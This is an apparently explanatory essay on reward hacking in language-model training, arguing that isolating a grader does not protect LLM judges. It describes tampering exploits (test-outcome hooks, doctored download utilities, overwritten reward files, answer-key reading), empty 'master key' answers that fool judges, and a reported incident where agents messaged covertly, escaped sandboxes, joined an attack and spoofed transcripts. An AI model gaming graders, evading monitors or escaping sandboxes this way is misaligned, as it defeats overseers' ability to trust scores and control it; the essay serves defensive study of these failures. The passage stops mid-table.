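# Why isolating the grader does not protect LLM judges that read policy outputs

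## How answers are graded in training, and what isolating the grader prevents

Reinforcement learning for a large language model starts with a model that already writes fluent text and trains it by scoring its answers. The model being trained, called the *policy*, answers a problem, and a mechanism called the *grader* gives the answer a score, called the *reward*. The training program then adjusts the policy so that answers like the high-scoring ones become more likely. The policy learns from the reward alone, without being shown how to solve the problem, so it also learns any other behavior that happens to earn reward. This failure is known as *reward hacking*.

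A policy can earn undeserved reward by *tampering* with the grader, which includes rewriting its tests, reading its answer key, and forging its verdict. Computer security offers a well-understood remedy: engineers *isolate* the grader so that the policy can affect it only through the answer it submits. Isolation does not limit what the answer itself can do to the grader. This matters most when the grader is a second language model, an *LLM judge*, because it has to read the policy's answer to score it and accepts some answers that are wrong or even empty.

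### One step of training

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a common method for using rewards to update the policy. Shao and colleagues introduced it in 2024, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) lists the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 among GRPO's successes.

For each problem, the policy writes several answers, say eight, and the grader scores each one, typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The training program then computes each answer's *advantage*, which measures how well it did relative to its group. *Range-GRPO* (2026) gives the standard formula, which subtracts the group's mean reward from the answer's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If the grader accepts two answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each accepted answer has an advantage of about +1.73 and each rejected one about −0.58.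 The update makes every token (the word fragments in which the model writes) of an accepted answer more likely in its context and every token of a rejected answer less likely. To keep the update small, training caps how much it can gain by changing the probability of any single token and adds a penalty that grows as the policy drifts away from a fixed reference model.

Older methods train a second network, a critic, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO doesn't need a critic because it compares each answer with the rest of its group. If the grader accepts all eight answers or none of them, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. Otherwise, the size of the update depends on how many answers in the group succeeded.

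This arithmetic uses the reward as a stand-in for whether an answer was right. If the grader accepted one of the two answers by mistake, that wrong answer receives the same +1.73 as the correct one, and GRPO applies that number to all of its tokens, including whichever ones caused the grader's mistake.

### Programs and models as graders

For a mathematics problem with a numerical answer, the grader can be a few lines of code. It stores the correct result, called the *reference answer*, and compares it with the final result it extracts from the policy's text. An ordinary program that applies fixed rules like these is a *rule-based verifier*. *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO as tailored to rewards that a program can check.

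Many different programs can solve the same programming task, so the grader runs a *test suite*, a collection of small programs that feed inputs to the submitted code and check its outputs. A test suite is also an ordinary program, but it has to execute the code the policy wrote, and that code can do much more than return a value.

Neither device works well when correct answers vary in form. If the reference answer is 1/2, a policy may write 0.5, 50%, "one half" or a fraction in typesetting code, and an exact comparison rejects all four. Programmers can add rules for decimals and percentages, but intervals, chemical names and algebraic expressions each need separate rules, and every gap in the rules penalises the policy for correct work. Other tasks, such as writing a summary, giving advice or writing a proof in prose, have no reference answer to compare with.

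In these cases, developers use an LLM judge. They give it the problem, the reference answer if there is one, the policy's answer, and an instruction to decide whether the answer is correct or how good it is. The training program converts the judge's reply into a number, and GRPO proceeds as before. The drawback is that the policy's text is now in the same input as the judge's instructions.

### Tampering in practice

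Most of the public evidence on tampering concerns coding agents, language models that edit files and run commands on a computer until they declare a task finished. Researchers have studied them mainly on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing models. But a benchmark task, like a training task, consists of an instruction, a workspace, a verifier and a reward.

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a nine-line exploit of SWE-bench, a benchmark built from real bug reports on GitHub. The benchmark applies the agent's changes inside a container, a walled-off software environment, and runs the project's tests in that same container. Before the tests run, it restores the official test files, so editing those gains nothing. But it does not remove new files, and the test runner automatically loads any file called conftest.py at the top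 of the project. An agent can submit such a file with a hook that rewrites every test's recorded outcome, so that the log lists failed tests as passed.

*Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent can fake success on Terminal-Bench, whose tasks take place at a command line. The agent replaces the system's download utility. When the test setup later calls the replacement to install its test runner, it gets a doctored runner that reports success whether or not the task is complete.

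In *Multi-step SWE*, Zeng, Liu and Lin (2026) attacked early versions of their benchmark's verifiers and found cruder exploits. One submission left a background process running that overwrote the reward file with a 1. Another opened the expected outputs by their full path and passed 62 of 133 cases that way.

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack, an auditing tool that directs a coding agent to look for such holes, and ran it on ten popular benchmarks. It reached near-perfect scores on nine without solving a task, and it logged 219 separate flaws. Models also find exploits without being told to look for them. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet hack their reward in more than 30% of evaluation runs. Buntz (2026), in *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*, adds that the rate reached 100% on certain tasks where the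 model could see the scoring function. In one of METR's cases, the model inspected the running program's call stack and took the answer the scorer had already computed. In *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking*, the developer Poolside reports that its own agent found the reference solutions in leftover version history in the task files. Removing the history stopped only the shallowest of several layers of hacks.

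All these attacks use access that the benchmark grants, and engineers can remove that access. They can grade in a separate environment and copy in only the files that the task asked for, which leaves the doctored download utility behind in the agent's workspace. They can keep tests and answer keys out of that workspace until grading begins, and mount anything that must be there as read-only. They can run submitted code as an unprivileged user that can neither open the expected outputs nor write to the reward file. *Multi-step SWE* did this to close both of the routes that its makers had found. Engineers can also take the score from the grader's own process instead of from a log or file that the submission can reach.

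Wang and colleagues also tried skipping the redesign and patching each exploit as it turned up. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits stopped working, but a second audit found new ones, and the share of hackable tasks fell by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench remained easy to exploit. The benchmarks that held up had strong isolation from the start. Where the agent and evaluator shared an environment, patches could not separate them.

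### What each isolation measure removes

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, estimated how much each measure achieves by itself. They began with more than 31,000 public agent runs on three benchmarks and had human annotators examine 456 of them in detail. Of these, 314 contained reward hacking, in 419 separate episodes. (The 456 are a selected set and include exploits that researchers deliberately elicited, so the proportion is no guide to how often agents cheat in general.)

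They then broke down the integrity of a score into seven conditions:

- *Observation*: protected material stays hidden from the agent.
- *Authority*: the agent cannot alter anything that belongs to the grader.
- *Handoff*: only declared files pass from the agent to the grader.
- *Provenance*: the reported score comes from the grader's own output.
- *Failure handling*: a crash, a timeout or garbled output counts as a failure.
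- *Release and reset*: logs, feedback and leftovers from one run do not contaminate another.
- *Semantic adequacy*: what the grader accepts is what the task meant to ask for.

The team worked out which recorded exploits each of six isolation mechanisms would have made impossible if deployed alone. A task counted as protected on a given condition only if the mechanism would have stopped every recorded episode that violated that condition on that task.

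| Mechanism, deployed alone | Effect on the exposed tasks |
|---|---|
| Separate verifier environment | Removes 82–95% on each of observation, authority, handoff and provenance |
| Hiding verifier files until grading | Achieves most of the separate environment's effect on observation |
| Read-only task files | Removes about a third on authority; only narrows handoff and provenance |
| Unprivileged user for the agent | Removes roughly half on observation and on authority |
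| Restricting system calls and privileges | Removes 2% |
| Blocking outbound network access | Removes 2% |

The separate verifier has the largest effect, and it needs no model call or special handling of particular exploits. Some of the exploits it missed used channels that the task had to leave open, such as a mail service the agent was supposed to query, or the one file it was supposed to deliver, which could carry a payload. Zheng and colleagues also checked each mechanism against a formal model of the grading process, and the two analyses agreed on the pattern but not the size of the effects. Neither analysis can show how agents would have responded, because the figures cover only old routes that a mechanism would have closed, and no agent ran again to look for new ones.

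Failure handling and semantic adequacy showed zero improvement under every mechanism in both analyses. Zheng and colleagues explain that these properties depend on how a verifier interprets a result, while isolation controls who can reach the verifier.

One of the two gaps is much easier to close than the other. A grader *fails open* when it treats a breakdown as a pass. Houlamy and colleagues found a programming task on which the benchmark's own grader recorded a pass five times even though the tests had crashed. Ordinary care in programming prevents this. In *Multi-step SWE*, the reward is zero if the build fails, a test group runs fewer cases than it declares, or time runs out.

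Isolating the grader does not ensure semantic adequacy, meaning that a passing grade shows the task was done as intended. Zheng and colleagues describe a task in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a small trusted program, the kernel, can check. The agent switched on a debugging option in its proof file that skips the kernel's check, then put an invalid term where the proof belonged. An isolated verifier rebuilt the whole project from scratch with this file and gave it full marks. The agent had not touched the verifier. It submitted the file through the authorised route, and the file's contents changed what the check meant. In a second task, which asked the agent to work out which telecom records belonged to the same customer, the agent found the hidden labels in a public repository and converted them into the required format. The resulting file passed ten tests. Because it was correct,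 comparing it with the reference answer could not have distinguished it from honest work.

### Keeping the verdict away from the submitted code

A separate verifier for code is still vulnerable because the submission runs inside it. If the tests and their expected values are in the same environment, the submitted code can reach them. Houlamy and colleagues designed SplitBench to remove this overlap by running each test separately from judging its result.

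In one SplitBench task, the agent must extend a small scripting language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2] yields "ace". When the agent has finished, SplitBench collects the files it changed within a permitted area and copies them onto a clean version of the project. A small program called an adapter then runs the modified language on the test expressions and returns the results. The adapter doesn't have the expected value, "ace". A separate, trusted component called the Oracle holds it and does the comparison. SplitBench treats everything in the environment where the code runs, including the adapter, as already under the attacker's control. A forged report of success has no effect, because the Oracle grades only by comparing values. It accepts those values only as a single piece of structured data of limited size, with each field declared and bounded in advance.

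Existing benchmarks can largely move to this design. Coding agents rewrote the grading of 180 out of 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 a task. The 180 comprised 68 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench and 112 of the 113 in DeepSWE, a set of long engineering jobs. Most of the other 22 tasks had a speed target or needed something other than a set of files, such as a running service or special system privileges. When the original and rewritten graders scored the same files, they agreed in 98.7% of 1,374 comparisons.

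In the attack campaign, Houlamy and colleagues had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 try to pass each converted task without solving it. The model tried each task twice, once with only a description of the design and once with access to all the grading code but not the expected answers. Its own safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 117 of the 139 completed attempts made with only the description (84%) and 126 of the 168 made with the code (75%).

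None of the remaining 64 passes came from a flaw in SplitBench. Two came from mistakes in converting a task (in one, a comment in the Oracle's code gave away the answer). Twelve used answers that were already public. Three faked the requested feature by producing the right outputs by other means. The other 47 exploited weak tests already in the original benchmark. For instance, one Terminal-Bench task requires the number of tokens in a dataset, and its test checks whether the right number appears anywhere in the answer file. The attacker submitted a file containing every whole number below ten million.

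Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge limits to the protection. They assume that the container holds, and they told the attacker not to try to escape it. They treat weak acceptance conditions as the task author's responsibility, outside the scope of the design. The Oracle checks only what a submission returns, not how it produced the result. On 87 of the DeepSWE tasks, the converted version checks the requested feature by value but still relies on the original test runner's report for regression tests, which check that old features still work. The campaign also gave one model only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge. This is decent evidence that the isolation works, but much weaker evidence about what a more persistent attacker could find in the tests.

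This design's strict limit on what reaches the grader does not carry over to an LLM judge. SplitBench can require a short value in a fixed format because its Oracle has a value to compare it with. A judge of free-form answers receives the answer itself, with the length and wording the policy chose. Wang and colleagues also list instructions planted for an LLM judge under their own heading in their catalogue of benchmark flaws, separate from failures of isolation.

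### Attack and repair after separation

If the remaining problem is what the verifier accepts, developers can try to repair the verifier. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong et al., 2026) automates this repair. A preliminary audit of 1,860 command-line tasks found exploits in 409, even though the attacking models could not see the verifiers' code. The method first moves the verifier into a separate environment, then alternates between two roles. A hacker model, which can see the verifier's code, looks for a way to pass without doing the task, and a fixer model patches the verifier to block it. A patch is kept only if a review finds that it has not changed the task, known honest solutions still pass, and a fresh solver can still complete the task from the instructions alone.

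A comparatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, did the hardening on 102 Terminal-Bench tasks. Three stronger models then attacked the result. Each figure is the percentage of attempts that earned the reward and that GPT-5.6-Sol, one of the three attackers, confirmed as hacks.

| Attacker | What it knew | Original | Separated | Separated and repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | No hints | 69.9 | 30.1 | 12.1 |
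| GPT-5.6-Sol | No hints | 43.5 | 19.9 | 7.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | No hints | 23.2 | 19.9 | 8.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Verifier's code | 99.3 | 96.1 | 63.1 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | Verifier's code | 82.4 | 89.9 | 49.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Verifier's code | 83.3 | 78.4 | 40.2 |

Separation alone more than halved the success rates of the two strongest models when they attacked without hints. It helped even more against attackers given publicly documented exploits, cutting Opus 5's success rate from 95.4% to 18.3%. It barely reduced success when attackers could read the verifier's code, and GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate rose. The contrast was greater on KernelBench, where the task is to write fast code for graphics processors. Separation cut GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate there from 85.5% to zero without hints, but the rate was still 96.9% when the model could read the verifier's code.

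Houlamy and colleagues point out that the verdict in this set-up is still produced where the submitted code runs, so some of the exploits that survive separation are tampering rather than the result of loose checks. In one task, fixing a bug in the astronomy library Astropy, the hacker first replaced the genuine tests with its own, which worked because the separated verifier copied over the whole project folder. When the fixer narrowed the transfer to a single file, the hacker disabled the numerical library's comparison function from inside that file. The fixer wrote a new comparison function, and the hacker found and overwrote that too. Later attacks fabricated answers for the specific test cases, skipped tests or made the program exit early. The audit also found many exploits that involved no tampering. A check that searched a configuration file for a required line accepted the line as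 a comment, where it has no effect. Another, for a script meant to clone a disk image, accepted a second name for the same file.

Separation still contributes to the combined procedure. When Zeng and colleagues ran the same loop without it, attacks by Opus 5 with the verifier's code in view succeeded 92.8% of the time instead of 63.1%. Leaving out the tests on patches lowered the attack success rate a little further, to 57.5%, but the verifiers began to reject legitimate work, so honest attempts at the tasks succeeded only 71.2% of the time, against 91.2% with the tests. With the full procedure, the attack success rate fell from 96.1% after separation to 76.8% after two rounds, 67.0% after ten and 63.1% after fifteen, with each further set of rounds reducing it by less.

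## The argument, premise by premise

The hardened verifiers held up better against some attackers than others, and a more capable policy might succeed even more often. Some protections don't weaken as the policy improves: if the policy has no route to the answer key, extra skill does not help it read the key. Protection is *capability-independent* if it holds however capable the policy is, as long as its stated assumptions hold. Engineers isolate graders to get this kind of protection, but isolating an LLM judge does not provide it.

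### Soundness against any prover

The theory of interactive proofs, which computer scientists began to develop in the 1980s, makes this idea exact. A *prover*, which may have far more computing power than the *verifier*, tries to convince the verifier that a statement is true. *Is it Easier to Prove Theorems that are Guaranteed to be True?* (2019) gives the standard definition, which has two conditions. *Completeness* requires that an honest prover can almost always convince the verifier of a true statement. *Soundness* limits what a dishonest prover P* can do with a false statement x:

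Pr[the verifier accepts x after interacting with P*] ≤ μ(|x|)

Here |x| is the length of the statement, and μ is a negligible function, meaning it shrinks faster than 1 over any polynomial as |x| grows. The condition must hold for every Turing machine P*, meaning any procedure a computer could run, with no limit on running time.

Freivalds' algorithm shows how a weak verifier can check a more powerful prover's claim (Thaler 2022, *Proofs, Arguments, and Zero-Knowledge*). Suppose the prover claims that multiplying the matrices A and B gives C. In the common form of the test, the verifier draws a random column r of zeros and ones and checks whether A(Br) equals Cr, which takes much less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong, the check fails at least half the time, so the chance that a wrong C passes twenty checks with fresh random columns is less than one in a million. Even a prover with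 unlimited computing power can't improve those odds, because it has to submit C before the verifier draws r.

A weaker guarantee, *computational soundness*, covers only provers that run in polynomial time, which roughly means provers limited to feasible amounts of computation. Thaler explains that such a protocol can have convincing "proofs" of false statements, as long as finding one takes enormous computing power. For example, if the protocol relies on a cryptosystem, a prover that could break it could cheat. *State of the Art Report* (2023), a survey of verified computation, also notes that a strong enough prover can break the assumptions behind these protocols. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, apply the same distinction to AI safety, with an AI model as the prover. They call the stronger guarantee, which covers provers with no computational limit, *statistical soundness*.

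Grading fits the same pattern, with the policy as the prover, the grader as the verifier, and "this output is a correct answer to this question" as the statement to be proved. A grader gives capability-independent protection if, under its assumptions, no policy, however capable, can get a wrong output accepted with more than a small fixed probability. Completeness also matters, because a grader that rejected everything would be sound but useless for training.

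### An unlimited policy against two graders

Suppose a policy of unlimited ability must count the ways to cover a 2-by-10 board with dominoes. The answer is 89. The grader is a short program on a separate machine that accepts a submission only if it consists of digits and the number they form equals the stored answer.

The policy can pass by counting the arrangements or by luck. If it knows only that the answer lies between 0 and 999, a random guess succeeds once in a thousand tries, and a group of eight guesses contains a success about 0.8% of the time. GRPO would reinforce the lucky guess, and a policy that met the same question often enough could learn to write 89 without learning to count. That answer would still be right, because the program accepts no wrong number, however capable the policy is.

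This grader depends on the stored answer staying secret. Agents at OpenAI got around a similar safeguard in July 2026 during tests on ExploitGym, a benchmark that asks an agent to exploit a given vulnerability in a piece of software and return a "flag", a string that proves it got in. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), some of these tasks were impossible because the vulnerability did not allow the attack. Within hours, agents had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags and could produce the right one for any of their tasks. The benchmark generated them with a hash-based message authentication code, a cryptographic function whose outputs nobody can feasibly predict without the key, but the default seed gave the right flags, so the agents did not have to break the function. METR's understanding is that a flag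 obtained this way would have earned a pass. The comparison still worked as designed, but a matching flag no longer showed that an agent had exploited anything.

In the next case, an LLM judge replaces the program on the separate machine. Its prompt contains the question, the reference answer 89, the policy's submission, and an instruction to reply YES if the two answers match. The policy may submit any text. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 1,000 tokens, there are 10^5000 possible full-length submissions, and the judge will return some verdict on every one. Its developers can have tested it on only a tiny fraction of them, mostly ones that resemble ordinary answers.

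A policy with unlimited computing power and a copy of the judge could try all the submissions and keep the wrong ones that the judge accepts. Without a copy, it could learn from its rewards which submissions work. Putting the judge on a separate machine stops neither search, though denying the policy a copy slows it down.

The *wrongly accepted set* consists of all outputs that are wrong and that a given grader nevertheless accepts. For the program that compares digits with 89, this set is empty. For a judge J, with a question q and a reference answer a*, it contains every wrong output o for which J(q, a*, o) = YES. The case against relying on isolation then has five premises:

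1. Isolation leaves the policy one means of influence, its submitted output o.
2. The verdict is a function J(q, a*, o) of the question, the reference answer and the output.
3. The wrongly accepted set is not empty for the LLM judges that researchers have tested so far.
4. Isolation does not change that set.
5. Training reinforces any member of the set that the policy samples.

If all five premises hold, protection depends on how large the set is and whether the policy reaches it. Both can vary with the judge and the policy while the isolation stays the same.

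### Whether isolation leaves only the output

The ExploitGym runs also show how isolation itself can fail. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes, which had no direct internet access according to OpenAI (2026). But the agents could install software through Artifactory, a shared package repository. METR found that agents noticed one another's activity there and began leaving messages by creating directories in its cache, which took only the permissions needed to install a package. About 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way. Some of them then used a previously unknown vulnerability in Artifactory to reach the internet, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

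METR believes the agents' main motive was to learn how ExploitGym's scorer worked so that they could fool it or tamper with it. They tried to alter logs, manipulate the scoring process and replace the programs they were supposed to exploit. In his summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents modified some action logs but that the team did not see them change the source of the transcripts.

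Some of these findings are estimates. The investigators had to rely on often-unreliable AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, and they studied only the period from July 7 to 13. The incident also happened during an evaluation of hacking ability, which is a harsher test of a sandbox than most training tasks. But Greenblatt adds that OpenAI itself says its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

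Watanabe (2026), in *The Off-Support Barrier*, generalizes from the same incident, arguing that a sandbox is a specification and the software that enforces it has bugs. Isolation therefore protects against policies of any ability only if that software has no usable hole. If it has one, the protection depends on the policy's ability, because a more able policy is more likely to find it.

Developers can at least state such assumptions precisely. *Avalon-M1* (Zarov, Course and colleagues, 2026) describes how its developers hardened the 147 environments they used to train a 120-billion-parameter model to work as a team of agents. The agents had administrator rights inside a sandbox run by gVisor, software that separates a contained program from the host computer. The developers trusted nothing inside the sandbox, but they did trust gVisor's kernel, the server that ran each environment, and outside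 services such as the network traffic filter.

One of their checks, which looks for replaced files, depends only partly on the limits of what agents can do. The environment server compares the time each file last changed with a record from the start of the task. An agent can forge a file's modification time, but forging its change time would require setting the system clock, which no agent can do from inside the sandbox as long as gVisor works. But the tools that list the files run inside the sandbox, so an agent that replaced several of them in a coordinated way could hide its changes. Zarov and colleagues have not seen an agent do this, and logs kept outside the sandbox would record the attempt.

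Failures like these make the argument's first premise false in some real systems, because the policy has means of influence besides its output. But they leave the LLM judge's existing weakness in place and give the policy another way to earn reward without doing the task. After a sandbox fails, engineers can identify the broken assumption and repair the software, but a judge can accept a wrong answer even when the sandbox works as designed.

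### What the verdict depends on

The notation for the verdict comes from *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which defines a judge as a function J(q, a*, o) that returns YES or NO. The judge's weights and instructions are part of J and stay fixed while it scores an answer.

Many real judges choose their words with some randomness, so the same output can pass once and fail the next time. J then gives a probability of acceptance instead of a verdict, and the argument still holds. Asking the judge several times and taking the majority may not help, because each repetition uses the same weights to read the same text, and a text that misleads the judge once is likely to mislead it again. Repetition helps Freivalds' verifier because it draws a new random column each time, after the prover has submitted C. Zhao and colleagues found that majority voting was not a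 reliable defence.

If a judge can search the web or open files, and the policy can alter what it finds there, the verdict depends on more than q, a* and o. This separate problem is a failure of isolation, and engineers can prevent it as they would if the grader were a program.

A judge may also read more than the policy's final answer. The ExploitGym agents wrongly believed that a model would read their full transcripts to check how they had obtained each flag, so they looked for ways to doctor the transcripts and developed a method of appearing to run one command while running another. Greenblatt reports that more than 7% of the transcripts in the team's dataset contained such false records. All those the team saw were small, obvious tests. In one, the transcript showed a command to print the word REAL and then wait, but the recorded output was SPOOFTEST and there was no wait. Showing a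 judge more of the policy's work can help it catch cheating, but it also gives the policy more text through which to influence the verdict.

An LLM judge receives the policy's output through the same input as its own instructions. The training software joins the instructions, the question, the reference answer and the policy's output into one prompt, which the network processes as a single sequence of tokens. The policy's words can therefore affect how the network handles everything that comes after them, including its verdict. Developers can add markers to show where the policy's output begins and ends, but in a standard model the markers are just more tokens in the same sequence.

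The UK's National Cyber Security Centre says in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* that current language models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data inside a prompt. *ASIDE* (2025) similarly notes that ordinary fine-tuning does not enforce a separation in standard models. It proposes changing the architecture to rotate the embeddings of data tokens, so that the same word enters the network as different numbers depending on whether it belongs to an instruction or to data. This gives the network a signal that whoever wrote the data cannot add or remove, though the network must still be trained to act on it.

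Engineers have solved this problem in older technologies by separating the channels. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recalls that telephone networks used to carry control signals on the same line as voices, so a caller could whistle commands to the switch. In the 1980s a new standard moved the commands to a separate channel, and whistling stopped working. Databases had a similar weakness because users could type database commands into a form. Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection* explains that parameterised queries fix this by preventing the database engine from interpreting the user's input as an instruction, whatever it contains. But TechRadar's *Prompt injection attacks might 'never be properly mitigated' UK NCSC warns* quotes an NCSC official as saying that there may never be an equally good fix for language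 models.

Even perfectly separating instructions from data would only partly protect the judge. A telephone switch can carry a voice and a database can store a name without interpreting either, but a judge has to interpret the policy's output to score it. Separation could stop the judge from obeying a sentence such as "mark this answer correct". It might not help with "Thought process:", which some judges accept as a solution even though it contains no instruction.

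### Whether every judge accepts some wrong answers

A single example is enough to show that the set of responses a judge wrongly accepts is not empty, and Zhao and colleagues found many. They gave judges responses containing only a punctuation mark or an opening phrase. Every general-purpose model they tested accepted some of these, although the rates varied enormously between models.

Showing that a set is empty is much harder. A judge that rejects ten known tricks on every problem has passed a useful test, but it may accept an eleventh. Watanabe makes the same point about neural networks in general. One bad input proves that a network is unsafe, but a proof of safety has to cover every input in the region of concern. He demonstrates this on small networks by calculating bounds on the output over a whole range of inputs. To certify one network as safe, he had to divide the range into 31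 parts and bound the output on each. The problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in the worst case as networks grow. A proof for a judge would also need an exact definition of a wrong answer, and developers often use an LLM judge because they cannot write one.

High accuracy does not stop a judge from being fooled either. Watanabe observes that two networks can agree on all the data that training draws on and still behave differently elsewhere. Two judges could therefore give identical verdicts on every ordinary answer and differ on strange ones. They would have the same *judge accuracy*, how often a judge is right on ordinary answers, but their *judge robustness*, how often a judge stays right on answers selected to fool it, could be very different. Watanabe's paper is a single-author preprint whose formal proofs he had not run through a proof checker, but this observation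 does not depend on them.

Rule-based verifiers also read the policy's text, so reading alone cannot be what makes a judge unsafe. A developer can often work out from a program's code exactly which texts it accepts, but nobody can work this out from a judge's weights. Suppose the domino grader allowed a full written solution and compared the last number in it with 89. It would accept endlessly many texts, including nonsense, but all of them would end with the right number. The Terminal-Bench check that accepted a file containing every whole number below ten million had a large wrongly accepted set, but anyone who read the check could describe the whole set in a sentence and shrink it by requiring the file to contain one number and nothing else.

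A perfectly robust judge would make the third premise false, so the rest of the argument would not apply to it. The argument does not prove that such a judge is impossible. The judge would have to reject every wrong answer and still accept the right ones, since a judge that always replies NO also accepts no wrong answers.

Interactive proofs allow a weak verifier to check a much stronger prover, but the classical results concern statements with an exact mathematical definition. Chen and colleagues study tasks that depend on something less clearly defined, such as a person's opinion of each passage in a long legal contract. They model that opinion as an *oracle*, which the verifier can query but cannot look inside, and they aim for a verifier that needs only a few queries. They cite a proof by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan that no single method of this kind works for every task with an oracle.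 If any one of the oracle's answers could change the result, the verifier would have to check them all.

Chen and colleagues avoid this obstacle for tasks in which the result stays the same when a small fraction of the oracle's answers change. Some of their protocols are sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power. But the guarantee concerns what the oracle would answer. If the oracle is an LLM judge reading passages the policy wrote, the policy may be able to mislead it about far more than a small fraction of them, and the protocol would then confirm a mistaken verdict.

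Computational soundness suggests a more modest aim, which is to ensure that finding an output the judge wrongly accepts takes too much computation. Cryptographers can base such a claim on a specific problem they believe is hard. Nobody has identified a comparable problem that a policy would have to solve to fool a judge, and the outputs already known to fool judges include a single colon.

### Why isolation leaves the set unchanged

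The wrongly accepted set depends on J and on what counts as a correct answer. Moving the judge to another machine, making its files read-only and protecting its recorded result change neither. A judge that accepts "Solution" as an answer to the domino question on one computer will accept it on another.

Zarov and colleagues reached the same conclusion about programs. They considered relying on runtime isolation alone, running each submission in a locked-down environment. They rejected the idea because isolation limits what a submission can do as it runs but not what it contains, so an agent can still build a table of answers into the submission.

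One of their agents did this in a task that asked for a compiler. The test programs were visible by design, and the sandbox also contained gcc, an established compiler. The agent ran gcc on the test programs and stored the results in a lookup table. The environment already checked submissions against altered copies of the tests to catch such tables, but the copies differed only in variable names and spacing, which the agent's lookup ignored. The table matched all 518 altered programs and scored 1,247, while the best honest compiler scored 289.

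A stricter sandbox would not have removed the table, but changing the grader worked. When the developers rewrote the tests more deeply, for example by expressing constants in another form, the table's failure rate rose from 0% to 98.6%. They regard generating new test programs for each submission as the complete fix. So a grader that is a program can also accept outputs it should reject, and isolating it does not reduce the set of such outputs.

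The premise needs two qualifications. First, some isolated designs also restrict the form of the submission, as SplitBench does by accepting only short, structured values. That restriction can remove members of the set, but putting the grader on a separate machine does not. Second, isolation can make the remaining members harder to find. GPT-5.6-Sol's attacks on the separated KernelBench verifier failed without hints and nearly always succeeded with the code in view. The verifier, and therefore the set, was the same in both cases, but hiding the code kept the attacker from reaching the set.

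### What training does when the policy finds a member

Suppose a policy trained with GRPO writes eight answers to a hard problem. Seven are honest but wrong attempts, and one is just the word "Solution". If the judge accepts only that one, its advantage is about +2.65 and each of the others gets about −0.38. The update makes the empty answer more likely and the honest attempts less likely. The effect is strongest when success is rare, as on problems the policy cannot yet solve.

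Training does not reinforce every accepted empty answer that the policy samples, because the rewards give no signal when every answer in a group passes. But this also means a policy that writes only accepted empty answers gets no signal from the rewards to stop. Only the penalty for drifting from the reference model pulls it back.

Zhao and colleagues discovered the weakness because one of their training runs ended this way. The judge was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available general-purpose model, and it had the reference answers. The policy drifted sharply from the reference model, and its responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens. It had learned to write opening phrases such as "Thought process:" with no solution, and the judge consistently rewarded them.

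The same thing can happen when the grader is a program. In one of Zarov and colleagues' environments, agents had to build an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level code format. A submission that printed "error" for every test earned 75% of the best honest score, because many of the tests expected an error. In 53 of 225 sessions, agents finished with exactly that score.

The danger depends on how likely the policy is to produce a text that the judge wrongly accepts, as well as on how many such texts exist. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts only one text, a particular sequence of 60 random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 there are 10^300 sequences of that length, so a policy would essentially never write that one by chance, and training would have nothing to reinforce. If the one text were instead a lone colon, a language model could easily produce it within a few thousand attempts, and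 would produce it more often after the first reward.

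## Answers with no content that judges accept

After their training run failed, Zhao and colleagues tried ten empty answers, including a lone colon, on a range of judges. The run had used REINFORCE, an older and simpler relative of GRPO, to train the policy, Qwen2.5-7B, which was much smaller than its judge. After training, the team gave the policy 5,000 new questions. It answered 94% of them with only "Thought Process:" and another 3% with only "Let's solve this problem step by step." Nearly all the other responses were variations on these openings. The judge passed about 90% of these responses.

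The judge could have rejected these responses without any skill in mathematics, because they contained no final answer to compare with the reference.

### How often judges accept them

Zhao and colleagues call their ten responses "master keys". Four are symbols (a blank space, a full stop, a comma and a colon). Three are English openings ("Thought process:", "Let's solve this problem step by step." and "Solution"). The other three are the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. They submitted each response as the complete answer to every question in five test sets, which contain 6,000 questions across many subjects, 5,000 open-ended reasoning questions (NaturalReasoning), 1,319 grade-school arithmetic problems (GSM8K), 5,000 high-school mathematics problems (MATH) and 933 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics contest.

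None of the ten responses contains a solution, so every acceptance is a mistake. The *false-positive rate* (FPR) of a response is the share of questions on which the judge accepts it.

Zhao and colleagues tested seven general-purpose models and three specialised judges, which are language models trained to grade answers, as well as judges they had retrained themselves. They instructed the general-purpose models to reply YES or NO, and to reply NO if the solution was "unclear, incomplete, or ambiguous", which covers answers with no content. They also switched off random sampling, so each judge gave its most likely reply and the mistakes were not due to chance.

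The table gives results for five of the general-purpose judges. "Worst response" means whichever of the ten had the highest FPR.

| Judge | Worst response, multi-subject set | Worst response, any set | Average, all responses and sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA3-70B | 79.7% | 95.1% (AIME) | 80.6% |
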